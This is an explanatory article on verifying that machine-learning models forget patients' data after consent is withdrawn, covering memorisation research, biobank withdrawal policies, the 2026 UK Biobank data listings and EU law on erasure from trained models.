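# Verifying That a Model Has Forgotten Data After Consent Is Withdrawn

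## What happens when someone withdraws data that has already trained a model?

When a person withdraws consent to the use of their data, the organisation that holds it can delete their records from its database, but this does not change a machine-learning model it has already trained on them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the idea under that name. The field has since run into a second, perhaps harder problem, which is how to check that a model has been changed in this way.

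Medicine is a good place to look at both, because patients could withdraw from research long before anyone trained models on their records, and biobanks have settled ways of handling withdrawal. A hypothetical hospital trains two models on the records of 100,000 patients. One reads chest scans and returns a probability for each of several diseases. The other is a general-purpose language model that the hospital trained further on its clinicians' notes to draft summaries and letters. Over the next year, 60 of the patients withdraw. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes withdrawal as a foreseeable part of a clinical model's life, especially when the training data are collected from the same patients over many years.

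### How training leaves a trace

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training starts with weights that are more or less random. The training program feeds in a few records, such as chest scans that radiologists have labelled, and measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this with the next few records. After many passes through the data, the weights are the accumulated result of all these small adjustments. The trained model doesn't use the original scans to run, so it would work just as well if the hospital destroyed them all.

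Training on a patient's scan slightly changes many of the model's weights, so the weights contain no separate record of her. Each change starts from the weights that earlier changes produced, so her scan also affects the changes that other patients' scans make afterwards. The hospital therefore cannot look up her contribution and subtract it.

For most patients the trace is faint. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data than about similar records from elsewhere. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* to measure the trace for each patient. Ideally, they would compare two models that differ only in whether one record was in the training data. They approximated this by training 200 models on random subsets of the patients in each of seven medical datasets, including scans, electrocardiograms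 and health records. For each record, they then estimated the probability that a model trained on it would be more confident than a model trained without it. This probability ranges from 0.5, when confidence does not reveal whether the record was used, to 1, when it always does.

Across whole datasets, the results were close to guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients scored close to 1. Bigger models made this much worse. In a set of skin photographs, the share of images scoring 0.95 or more rose from none, with a network of about 1.5 million weights, to one in ten, with a far larger network that had also trained on millions of ordinary pictures. Unusual patients tended to be the most exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly thirteen times as common in the most exposed one per cent as in the whole dataset, even though the models' only task was to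 grade breast density. Knolle and colleagues connect this to a theory that a model has to fit its odd cases closely to do well on new odd cases. If that is right, some of the trace is a by-product of the accuracy the hospital wanted, and careful engineering will not remove all of it.

For the hospital, then, the 60 withdrawals are not 60 equal problems. Perhaps 55 of those patients left next to nothing that anyone could detect, and a handful left a great deal. (The split is a guess; the point is that an average over the 60 would hide it.)

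### When the trace becomes a copy

At the far end of the scale, a model can hold a record more or less whole. Researchers call this memorisation, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable account of it for language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. It has memorised a training passage if it gives that passage a higher probability than the passage's general predictability can explain. Extraction is a narrower concept that means getting the model to reproduce the memorised passage in its output.

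A model can memorise much more of a text than people can extract from its output. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on books in its training data. Using a later book by the same author as a baseline, since the model could not have memorised it, they found that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet someone allowed 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to extract only about 12.3% of the book word for word. The rest of the memorised text is still in the weights, but the model produces it so rarely that extracting the least likely passages by sampling would take longer than the age of the universe. They found practically no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, another book in the same training data. Neither a text's presence in the training data nor its absence from the output is good evidence of how much of it the model memorised.

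A model can also reproduce text verbatim without having memorised it. When Cooper and colleagues gave another language model, OLMo 2, the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, it produced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) exactly in 7.5% of cases. The rate was about 1.8% for comparable passages that postdated its training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable prose. Clinical notes are full of such prose. If the hospital's text model writes that a patient has no known drug allergies, in the exact words of a withdrawn patient's note, the match is not evidence that it memorised that note, because thousands of other notes contain the same phrase.

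Rare sentences should worry the hospital more. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of the dangers for healthcare, reports that language models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. They can do so even without overfitting, which means fitting the training data so closely that the model does worse on new cases. Models that generate images can pose a greater risk. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that, in tests on several sets of patient scans, the models had memorised about 37% of the patient data, and about 69% of the supposedly synthetic scans were copies of real patients' scans. The hospital's scan reader outputs disease probabilities, so it cannot leak a scan this directly, but a hospital that also generates artificial scans to share with researchers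 would need to take this risk seriously.

It is often hard to tell whether a medical model has memorized a patient's record or learned a general clinical pattern. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with two 36-year-olds. A model should suggest tuberculosis for one with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and a sore knee merely because that person's tuberculosis diagnosis was in the training data. The paper tests a model trained on coded hospital records. Given only a patient's age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance. It did better with more of the record, which could reflect either clinical knowledge or memorization. A few cases looked suspicious. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and almost nothing else on file, the model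 produced a diagnosis of alcohol abuse in 31% of its simulated futures. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged the case for further testing, though falls and heavy drinking are associated, so this prediction may also reflect a general clinical pattern.

### Where a withdrawn record survives

Traces of withdrawn data can remain outside the model's weights as well as in them. Cao and Yang use the word "lineage" for everything derived from a piece of data: the copies, the statistics, the models, and whatever those produce in turn. One of their colleagues encountered the problem after lending his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The colleague's phone kept sending him news about the programme even after he had deleted the search from his history.

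At the hospital, a patient's record might by now exist in all of these places:

- the source database, where it is a row that staff can find and delete;
- copies that outside researchers downloaded for approved projects;
- the training sets, which are files of scans and notes that engineers extracted and cleaned, probably in several versions;
- the weights of the scan model and the text model;
- descendants of those models, such as a version that another clinic fine-tuned (trained further) on its own patients, or a distilled version, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate the first;
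- a retrieval store, which is a collection of documents that the text system searches while it composes an answer;
- logs and prompt histories, including any note that a doctor once pasted into a question;
- backups of everything above.

Deleting the record in one of these leaves the others unchanged. The retrieval store is easy to clear because the patient's documents stay separate from the weights, so removing them is mostly ordinary file deletion. Porter and colleagues suggest that hospitals might prefer this design for data whose owners may withdraw, but they add that the prompt histories, retrieval logs, any fine-tuning data and the underlying language model still need attention. They also want hospitals to keep earlier versions of a model in case an update turns out to be unsafe. That is sensible, but each version from before a withdrawal still carries the influence of the withdrawn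 patient's data, and restoring it would bring that influence back into use.

Copies held by others are harder to deal with. The oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026), a research database with health data on half a million British volunteers, reported that someone had offered de-identified participant data for sale in China. The offer came to light in April. According to AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026), three research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) reported that by June the database was planning to recall earlier downloads and seek assurances that researchers had deleted the data from their own servers. Such assurances may be the best that anyone can get. Deleting data from the source database does not remove it from a university server abroad unless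 somebody there acts, and it has no effect on any model the university has trained in the meantime.

### Three things a person may want gone

People who withdraw may want different things. Some want the hospital to stop using their record. It can do this by leaving the record out of every later training run, without changing the models it already has.

Others want the record's influence removed from the existing models. This is the aim of machine unlearning in the strict sense, and it requires new weights.

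Still others want the information itself gone, so that no model can reveal that they had a certain disease. Removing their data's influence does not guarantee this. Suppose one of the 60 is a woman with a rare inherited condition, and her brother, also a patient, leaves his data in. His notes mention her diagnosis, so a text model could have learned it from them without training on her record. The general-purpose model the hospital started with might also have learned it from a newspaper article. Porter and colleagues note that unlearning in a fine-tuned model can remove only what the fine-tuning added.

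*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that language models memorize a passage from similar passages as well as from exact repeats, and that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact duplicate. Hospital records probably contain many near-duplicates, since the same paragraph passes from discharge summary to referral letter to clinic note. If a hospital removes the summary but overlooks the letter, the removal may have little effect on what the model remembers.

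Conversely, a text model might refuse every question about the woman while her record's influence on the weights remained intact. She might or might not be content with that, and it would help if the hospital told her which of the three it was offering.

### What counts as forgetting, and who can tell

Researchers usually describe unlearning in terms of the data's influence on the model. The forget set contains the records to be removed, here everything that the 60 patients contributed. The retain set contains the records from the other 99,940 patients. The reference model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the changed model resembles it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, uses the same setup. Formal definitions specify how close the resemblance must be, but chance complicates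 this because two training runs on the same data will usually end with different weights.

A scan model can forget a patient and still read her scan correctly. If she had an ordinary pneumonia, the reference model, trained on the other 99,940 patients, would very likely recognise it, and so should the unlearned model. If the unlearned model did conspicuously badly on her scan, it would differ from the reference model, and that difference would reveal that her data had once been used in training.

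A hospital that uses a shortcut to avoid the expense of retraining would normally have no reference model to compare the result with. Building one means training again from the beginning, and a hospital that had done that would just put the new model into service.

The patient is in an even weaker position. She receives a letter stating that the hospital has removed her data from its models. The provider, meaning whoever holds the model, makes this claim about its own work. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) points out that the person asking for removal rarely sees the training process or the inside of the resulting model. At most she can query the model, and the provider controls the answer. The hospital may be no better off if it rents its text model from a vendor, since it then has no access to the weights and has to rely on the vendor's statement.

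If a patient's record barely affected the model, the model's outputs for her will be almost identical before and after the record is removed. Someone who looks only at the outputs may then be unable to tell an honest hospital that removed the record from one that did nothing but still sent a letter confirming the removal.

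## What does withdrawal mean in medical research?

The right to withdraw from medical research began as a way for people to stop an experiment on their own bodies. For people whose records are in a large research database, it is now mostly a way to stop new studies from using those records. A trained model fits neither case well, because people may keep using it after the study that produced it has ended.

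### From ending an experiment to stopping future use

The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the trial of Nazi doctors who had forced people to undergo experiments. Under the Code, a subject could end an experiment if he had reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to him. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) point out in *The evolution of withdrawal* that this is narrow by later standards. Under that wording, a subject who could bear the experiment but had changed his mind had no clear right to stop it.

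The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki dropped the condition and lets participants withdraw their consent "at any time without reprisal". Protection from reprisal matters because many participants are also patients, who might otherwise fear losing their treatment if they left a study.

Guidelines from the early 2000s went further. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration on genetic data, researchers should handle the data and samples of someone who withdraws according to that person's wishes. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which represents biomedical scientists, wanted subjects to be able to have stored material destroyed. Melham and colleagues suspect that this was the "high watermark of withdrawal". The Council's 2009 guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease across populations, were more cautious. Researchers still had to stop collecting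 data about anyone who withdrew, but they could keep what they already had if they had made this clear at the start.

Biobanks explain much of the retreat. A biobank stores samples and health data for many different studies, most of them not yet planned when participants join. Melham and colleagues argue that joining one means consenting to a set of rules about who may use the material and for what, since participants can't know what the studies will be. A volunteer in a drug trial withdraws as soon as she refuses the next dose, but a biobank participant has to fill in a form, and by then researchers may have copied her data, merged it with other people's and published averages from which nobody can pick out her share. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawal from a biobank can only mean forbidding uses that have not yet begun.

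The World Medical Association took much the same position in its Declaration of Taipei, which deals with health databases and biobanks. The declaration, as quoted in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove, 2025), lets people ask at any time for their identifiable data to be removed from a database and their samples from a biobank, but this "applies to future use". It also limits the withdrawal of data to identifiable data. Once a biobank has irreversibly removed everything that links the data to a person, it may be unable to find the records of someone who withdraws.

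### The options biobanks offer

UK Biobank gives participants a choice of three kinds of withdrawal. UK Biobank defines them as follows:

- **No further contact.** UK Biobank stops contacting the participant directly. It keeps and uses the information and samples it already has, and it goes on obtaining new information from her health records.
- **No further access.** UK Biobank stops contacting her and stops obtaining new information about her. Researchers can still use what she provided earlier.
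- **No further use.** UK Biobank stops contact and collection, and destroys all the information and samples she provided, so that they are no longer available to researchers.

The first option is milder than it might sound. Someone who chose it thinking she had left would keep supplying new medical records for years.

Few people choose any form of withdrawal. According to UK Biobank's oversight committee, by spring 2026 about 2,000 of the 500,000 participants had withdrawn fully since recruitment began, and about 10,000 had asked for no more contact while leaving their data and samples in use. Without the no-contact option, those 10,000 would have had to accept unwanted letters or withdraw their data.

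Other programmes have different withdrawal terms. Melham and colleagues collected the terms of several biobanks in 2014, including LifeGene in Sweden, CARTaGENE in Canada and HUNT in Norway. For comparison, Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* and Million Women Study's *How can I withdraw from the study?* give the terms of two British programmes, the second of which is a long-running Oxford study of women's health. The table shows the fullest withdrawal that each programme offers.

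| Programme | What happens on full withdrawal | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | It destroys the information and samples | Analyses already done, a record for audit, and perhaps remnants of samples that it cannot trace (from its 2007 framework) |
| LifeGene | "No further use", the last of three levels with the same names as UK Biobank's | A minimal administrative record, kept apart from the main database |
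| CARTaGENE | Researchers can no longer get the data and samples from the biobank | Data and samples already used in current or completed studies |
| HUNT | It deletes the data and destroys the samples | De-identified data and material in ongoing projects |
| Our Future Health | It destroys the data and samples | Research already under way, datasets prepared for release before the withdrawal, and data needed for audit, archives and troubleshooting |
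| Million Women Study | It stops new use of the data and samples | Anonymised datasets that researchers are already analysing, and a simple record so that nobody contacts her again |

Partial withdrawal from Our Future Health works like UK Biobank's "no further access". The programme stops contacting the participant and collecting new health records, but continues to use the data it already holds. Full withdrawal has a rather early cut-off, which is when the programme prepares a dataset for release. If it prepares the dataset on Monday, the record of someone who withdraws on Tuesday stays in it.

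The biobanks' wording tends to blur the difference between data that stays in published results and data that stays in ongoing projects. Nobody can take one woman out of a published average without the original data, and changing the average would not change the copies that people have already read. Researchers on an ongoing project, however, could usually delete her row from their file and run the analysis again. HUNT does not ask them to because, it says, its partners need to know that they can finish their projects without new restrictions. That may be a good reason, but it is a decision about whose interests come first, while the phrase "it will not be possible" suggests that the data cannot be removed. A trained model resembles the ongoing project more than the published average, at least while someone still has the training data, because the provider could retrain it without her data.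 The main obstacle is usually the expense.

Biobanks also have reasons to keep a little information about a participant who withdraws. Without a record of her withdrawal, a biobank might write to her again. LifeGene also wants to know who tends to withdraw and whether their leaving distorts its findings. If too many people with one disease left, for example, the remaining participants would give a misleading picture of it. Our Future Health keeps audit files so that it can answer later queries or complaints, including the participant's own, according to its *Participant privacy notice*. Melham and colleagues add that others can check completed research only if at least an archival record remains. Even the fullest withdrawal therefore leaves some record, and a truthful confirmation letter would mention it.

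### How a withdrawal reaches the researchers

UK Biobank used to email researchers lists of participants who had withdrawn, and the researchers had to remove the matching rows from their own files. This relied on thousands of teams reading these emails and acting on them.

Most of them now work on the UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers analyse the data without, in principle, taking participants' records away. That makes a firmer method possible, and UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* sets it out. In October 2025 DNAnexus, the company that provides the platform, began offering researchers a voluntary update that removes withdrawn participants from a project. From 1 April 2026 it was to enforce the update. Each project has a grace period, and researchers get at least two weeks' notice before it ends. On the day of enforcement they lose two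 things:

- files covering the whole study population that include the withdrawn participant, such as the ones that list everyone in a genetic dataset;
- the project's database, without which the tool for browsing and selecting groups of participants no longer works properly.

To get the files back, a researcher has to start the update from the platform's menu and complete it, which takes a day or two. This design is sensible because a team that ignores the notice cannot keep using the old official files.

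It doesn't cover the files that researchers make for themselves, though. In *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, a discussion on UK Biobank's forum, a researcher asked what to do about saved files of individual-level data that the automated process would not filter. One idea was to write a program to check them against the latest list of consenting participants. That would work for a table with one row per person, but not for a neural network, which is also a file made from participants' data but has no rows to delete.

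### Models already trained on biobank data

Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a researcher who trains a model on participants' records owns the design and may license it. The researcher also owns the model's weights but must return them to UK Biobank, which can pass them on to other researchers. The researcher may share the trained model with outsiders unless someone could use it to retrieve participants' data, generate equivalent records or otherwise replace the original database. UK Biobank treats sharing such a model as equivalent to giving away the data, and forbids it.

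This guidance protects confidentiality and does not cover what should happen to a model when someone in its training data later withdraws. Suppose a team trained a model to read scans in 2024 and returned the weights to UK Biobank, and a participant chose "no further use" in 2026. UK Biobank would destroy her scans, but their influence would remain in the weights, which it could still be giving to new researchers. The three withdrawal options date from a time when the result of a study was normally a paper, and they do not make clear whether sharing the weights is a new use of her data or the result of an old one.

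The rule on sharing also leaves the researcher to decide whether a model can reproduce its training data. This is hard to judge because a language model can hold a lot of text without readily producing it, as Cooper and colleagues' work on books showed. UK Biobank's own oversight committee wrote in June 2026 that where models train on participant-level data, there is "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt them to reproduce that data, and asked for an expedited review.

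### The April 2026 listings

The sale listings in China showed how much the system depended on researchers keeping their word. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank by email that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank, whose own monitoring had missed the listings, found three that appeared to offer participants' records. One advertised tables covering all 500,000 people, including coded diagnoses. Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

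UK Biobank believes that in all three cases people altered records on the research platform and exported them. Researchers were allowed to download their results, and no check stopped them from presenting participants' data as results. In two of the cases, according to the hospitals concerned, the person responsible was not registered on the project and had used a colleague's account. UK Biobank suspended the platform at the government's request on 23 April, about three weeks after enforced withdrawals were due to begin.

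UK Biobank then had to get the data returned or deleted. Its standard contract (UK Biobank, 2022) forbids researchers from passing data to any unauthorised person and lets UK Biobank demand the data's immediate return or destruction after a breach. It banned the institutions involved, and the lead researcher at one hospital confirmed that the project had deleted everything, though even watching a researcher delete a file would not rule out another copy elsewhere. The oversight committee acknowledged that its account relied heavily on what the institutions had told it, and that it had little opportunity to verify this independently.

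The older downloads are a bigger problem. Until 2024, researchers could routinely download participants' data to their own computers, on condition that they deleted the data when the project ended. The committee counted about 1,500 institutions allowed to do this. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deletion, although their contracts had run out. Perhaps most of them had deleted the files and neglected the paperwork, but nobody knew. The committee recommended auditing some of the confirmations according to risk.

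Some participants' data had already been published online by accident. In 2022, UK Biobank first found data that a researcher had published in an online code repository, and it later found more. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that a March 2026 investigation by *The Guardian* found dozens of exposures. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's cooperation, a reporter found that person's records using their month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

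The listings prompted some participants to leave. By 22 May 2026, UK Biobank had received 276 withdrawal requests and confirmed 158, most of them for "no further use". Another 109 people had not yet decided. The confirmed withdrawals were fewer than four in every 10,000 of the 425,000 people it could contact, but they were more in a month than in a normal year, if the earlier 2,000 withdrawals were spread evenly over the years since recruitment began in 2006. Press reports about researchers in China had earlier led to 166 withdrawals, and reports about insurance companies to 31. "No further use" is the strongest option UK Biobank has. It keeps people's records out of new research, but it cannot destroy copies that someone exported before they withdrew, and those copies were presumably why many of them left in 2026.

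Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that vetting researchers beforehand could not have prevented this by itself, and that once researchers have access, biobanks need to log what they do, check what they take away and have the power to suspend them. UK Biobank has moved in that direction and plans to check every file that leaves the platform. As of mid-November the platform was still closed. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that an independent security firm had approved the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and health-data authorities to readmit researchers in stages. Checking exports should make another leak much harder, but it won't affect files that left before the checks began.

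### Is a limited right to withdraw a real right?

These exceptions make it fair to question how much the right is worth. *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025), a paper on withdrawal in the European Union and the rest of the European Economic Area, is subtitled "A weak right wrapped in empty promises?". A participant who reads that she may leave at any time could reasonably expect more than exclusion from studies that have not started yet.

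Rothstein and colleagues complain instead that people rarely use their right to withdraw. They imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a blood sample and lets researchers follow her health records indefinitely. Years later, those records include a mental illness or domestic violence. She might well object, but nobody asks her, and she has probably forgotten agreeing. American privacy rules allow such open-ended access because a research authorisation can give its expiry date as "none". Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to future records to a period such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again. Researchers would keep the older data of anyone they could not reach, so the harm to research would be smaller than it first appears.

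Melham and colleagues defend limited withdrawal, provided that biobanks explain the limits before people join. They think several levels of withdrawal serve participants better than a single exit, because people may want to stop receiving letters or sharing new records without wasting what they have already given. The 10,000 UK Biobank participants who turned down contact but left their data in use are decent evidence for offering several levels. Melham and colleagues would also let people use an online account to return to an earlier level or take a break during a difficult year. Returning would be harder if withdrawal involved destroying samples, since a biobank can't restore them.

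People have never fully agreed that biobank participants should have a right to withdraw. Helgesson and Johnsson's *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples* (2005) found no explicit argument for the right in the guidelines it examined. It still concluded that autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust in research were sufficient reasons to grant the right, though it would let participants waive it in certain cases. Patients are also divided. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* (2013), 62.6% of the patients surveyed wanted to be able to withdraw at any time. The same paper cites 71.2% support in a survey in Alberta and 28.8% among 600 patients in Egypt.

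On balance, Melham and colleagues seem right that a right to withdraw only from future research can still be a real right. It lets a person stop all new research on her records, and a biobank that tells her in advance what it will keep has not deceived her. But this defence works only if the future uses do stop. UK Biobank began enforcing withdrawals on its platform only in 2026, and it could not say whether hundreds of institutions still had files they should have deleted. Those unchecked copies give a participant more reason for doubt than the finished studies, which her biobank had told her it could not undo.

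## Does the law require a trained model to forget?

European Union law can require a trained model to forget a patient's data if three conditions hold. The patient must have a legal ground for erasure, such as withdrawing the consent that the hospital relied on. The case must not fall under an exception, and the model itself must contain personal data. The last condition is the hardest to settle, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

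The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, directly addresses withdrawal from research in its GDPR guidance, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft in April and took comments until 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, so the final wording may differ.

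### Withdrawal and erasure are separate rights

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw their consent at any time, but the withdrawal applies only to future processing. If the hospital trained its scan model in March and a patient withdraws in September, the March training remains lawful. From September the hospital must stop any processing that relied on her consent. The EDPB says it must also delete or anonymise her data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them, and she should receive confirmation of the erasure.

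Article 17 gives people a separate right to erasure, and withdrawn consent is one ground for it. The right also applies when the organisation no longer needs the data, when it used them unlawfully, or when the person has successfully objected to their use. A patient who wants her records erased would do well to ask for this explicitly when she withdraws consent.

A patient's rights also depend on what she consented to. Research ethics and laws on matters such as clinical trials govern consent to take part in a study. The GDPR treats consent as one of several legal bases for processing personal data, and a hospital may rely on another, such as a research task in the public interest. A patient may give both kinds of consent on the same form, although the EDPB wants the form to keep the two requests clearly apart.

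A patient at a public university hospital could therefore have signed a consent form that was never the hospital's legal basis for using her data. When she withdraws, she leaves the study, but she can't demand erasure on the ground that she withdrew consent to the processing. She can instead object under Article 21, for reasons specific to her situation. One of the EDPB's examples is a rare disease, which might identify a patient even after researchers replace her name with a code. The hospital could still refuse if it needed her data for research in the public interest. Two patients who signed nearly identical forms at different hospitals may have quite different rights.

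Only the privacy notice will tell a patient which legal basis her hospital chose.

### When researchers can refuse

Article 17(3)(d) lets researchers refuse erasure if it would probably make their research impossible or "seriously impair" it. The EDPB reads this narrowly. Researchers have to consider each request individually and show that they strictly need the data. In a large study, losing a few people's data probably does little harm, so a refusal would be hard to justify. It is easier to justify in a small study, where each person's data strongly affect the result, or in an ongoing study of long-term trends.

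In the EDPB's worked example, an institute is studying the history of a piece of open-source software. A developer who has changed his first name asks the institute to delete an entry under his old name. The institute may refuse, because its history has to show who worked on the software at each point.

With 60 withdrawals among 100,000 patients, the hospital could hardly claim on numbers alone that erasure would ruin its research. It would probably object to the cost of retraining instead, and it isn't clear that a high cost counts as damage to the research. The exception covers only scientific research, so once the hospital uses the scan model in ordinary care, it would have to show that this use is still research or find another exception.

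Unusual patients may be worse off. Knolle and colleagues found that these patients tend to leave the clearest trace in a model, and their data is also what a researcher could most plausibly call indispensable. Someone with the only case of a disease in the dataset might therefore benefit most from erasure but have the weakest claim to it. The EDPB says that if the hospital expects to refuse such requests, it should tell patients so in the information it must give them about how it uses their data.

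### Does a model contain personal data?

Article 17 applies to the stored records, but it applies to the model only if the weights contain personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person.

In 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that authorities have to judge each model separately. Some models are never anonymous, such as one that a developer has fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. A model with no such purpose is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it or obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not.

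Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a model with a low average risk still isn't anonymous if a handful of patients remain exposed. The assessment has to cover all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on how unusual the training records are, what other information people could combine with the model, and how much time and money an attack would take. A model that anyone can download may also need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only hospital staff can use.

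The provider has the burden of showing this. Authorities can ask how it chose and filtered the data, whether it used protections such as differential privacy (adding calibrated noise during training to limit each record's influence), and which attacks it tested. One such attack is membership inference, in which someone tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The EDPB warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the provider tried. If an authority can't confirm from the provider's documents that the protections were effective, it may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

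The Hamburg data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper on large language models in July 2024. It argued that a language model breaks text into fragments and stores only numerical relationships between them, which no longer carry information about a particular person. An output that matches someone's details does not prove that the model stored them, since the match could be a coincidence. On this view, people can exercise their rights over the prompts and outputs of an AI system, but the model itself contains no personal data to erase.

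The EDPB's position is more convincing. Information can relate to a person even when only software can decode it, and Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages from a language model, which makes it hard to argue that storing data as numbers always destroys the original. Hamburg's conclusion may still be right for many models, perhaps including the hospital's scan reader. But if each model is judged separately, somebody has to test it before a patient can know whether she has a right to erasure from it.

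Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records, without identifying details, to an independent research institute. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them. By the same reasoning, a model's weights might be personal data for the hospital that trained it and anonymous for a clinic that bought it. A cloud company that only runs the model for the hospital couldn't use this argument, because the hospital's ability to identify patients counts for the company too.

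Under the guidelines, data are anonymous if no one could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that these guidelines are also a draft and that the EDPB invited comments until 30 October 2026.

### What would erasure from a model involve?

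The French data protection authority, CNIL, addressed this question in its 2025 recommendations on people's rights over AI systems. If a model contains personal data and the provider still has the training set, CNIL prefers that the provider retrain the model without the data of the person who made the request. The provider can collect requests and retrain at intervals. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts other measures, such as filters that stop personal data from appearing in the output. It prefers general filters to a list of the people who have objected, which is sensible because such a list would itself be a record of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

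The UK Information Commissioner's Office addresses models that contain training examples by design in its guidance on AI and data protection. A k-nearest-neighbours model, for example, classifies a new case by comparing it with stored ones. The office says that a request to erase data from such a model may require the provider to retrain or delete the model, and that the cost may not be prohibitive for an organisation with a well-organised system for training and releasing models.

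In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB more cautiously suggests that providers could let people report memorised data and then assess unlearning techniques in response. This is an optional safeguard that can help a provider justify training on the basis of its legitimate interests, not a general duty to unlearn after every withdrawal. Another such safeguard is to wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object before the model is trained.

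Ireland's Data Protection Commission also concentrates on the period before release. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which the Commission's staff discuss products with companies before the companies start using people's data. The document's observations on AI include chapters on transparency, the right to object and data minimisation, but none on erasure.

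A dispute about a church register may affect whether filters are enough. In 2021, a Belgian man baptised in 1955 asked the diocese of Ghent to delete every reference to him. The diocese crossed out his entry but left it legible, and noted that he had left the Church. Belgium's data protection authority ordered erasure, the diocese appealed, and a Brussels court referred the case, C-12/25, to the EU's Court of Justice. On 1 October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the judges, concluded that a legible strike-through is not erasure, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*.

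Under Medina's opinion, the diocese could still defend keeping the entry by showing compelling legitimate grounds or by relying on the exceptions for public-interest archives and historical research. Catholic bishops argue that the register records a lasting historical and sacramental fact rather than current membership, according to The Catholic Herald's *EU bishops defend baptismal records against GDPR right to erasure* (2026). InfoVaticana's *El Tribunal de Justicia de la UE resolverá en 2027* (2026) reports that Medina also thinks the diocese need not erase the fact that a baptism took place at a certain time and place. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating and should rule in 2027.

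An output filter looks rather like the line through the man's name. It stops the model from repeating a patient's details but leaves them in the weights for anyone with direct access. The EDPB similarly notes that measures on outputs may reduce the risk from queries without affecting direct extraction. The comparison isn't exact, because anyone can read a crossed-out name, while recovering a patient's details from weights may take so much effort that the law would treat the model as anonymous. But if the details can be recovered with reasonable effort and the Court follows Medina, a provider would struggle to argue that a filter counts as erasure.

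### Orders to delete a model

European authorities can order broader erasure than an individual can request. The EDPB says that when a provider has trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The authority should weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach and the feasibility of the remedy, and may consider whether the provider can retrain the model. If the provider has made the model anonymous, the original breach should not affect the model's later use.

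This power is poorly suited to withdrawn consent, because a patient who gave valid consent and later changed her mind hasn't shown that the original training was unlawful. She would have a stronger case if the hospital ignored her withdrawal and used her record in the next training run.

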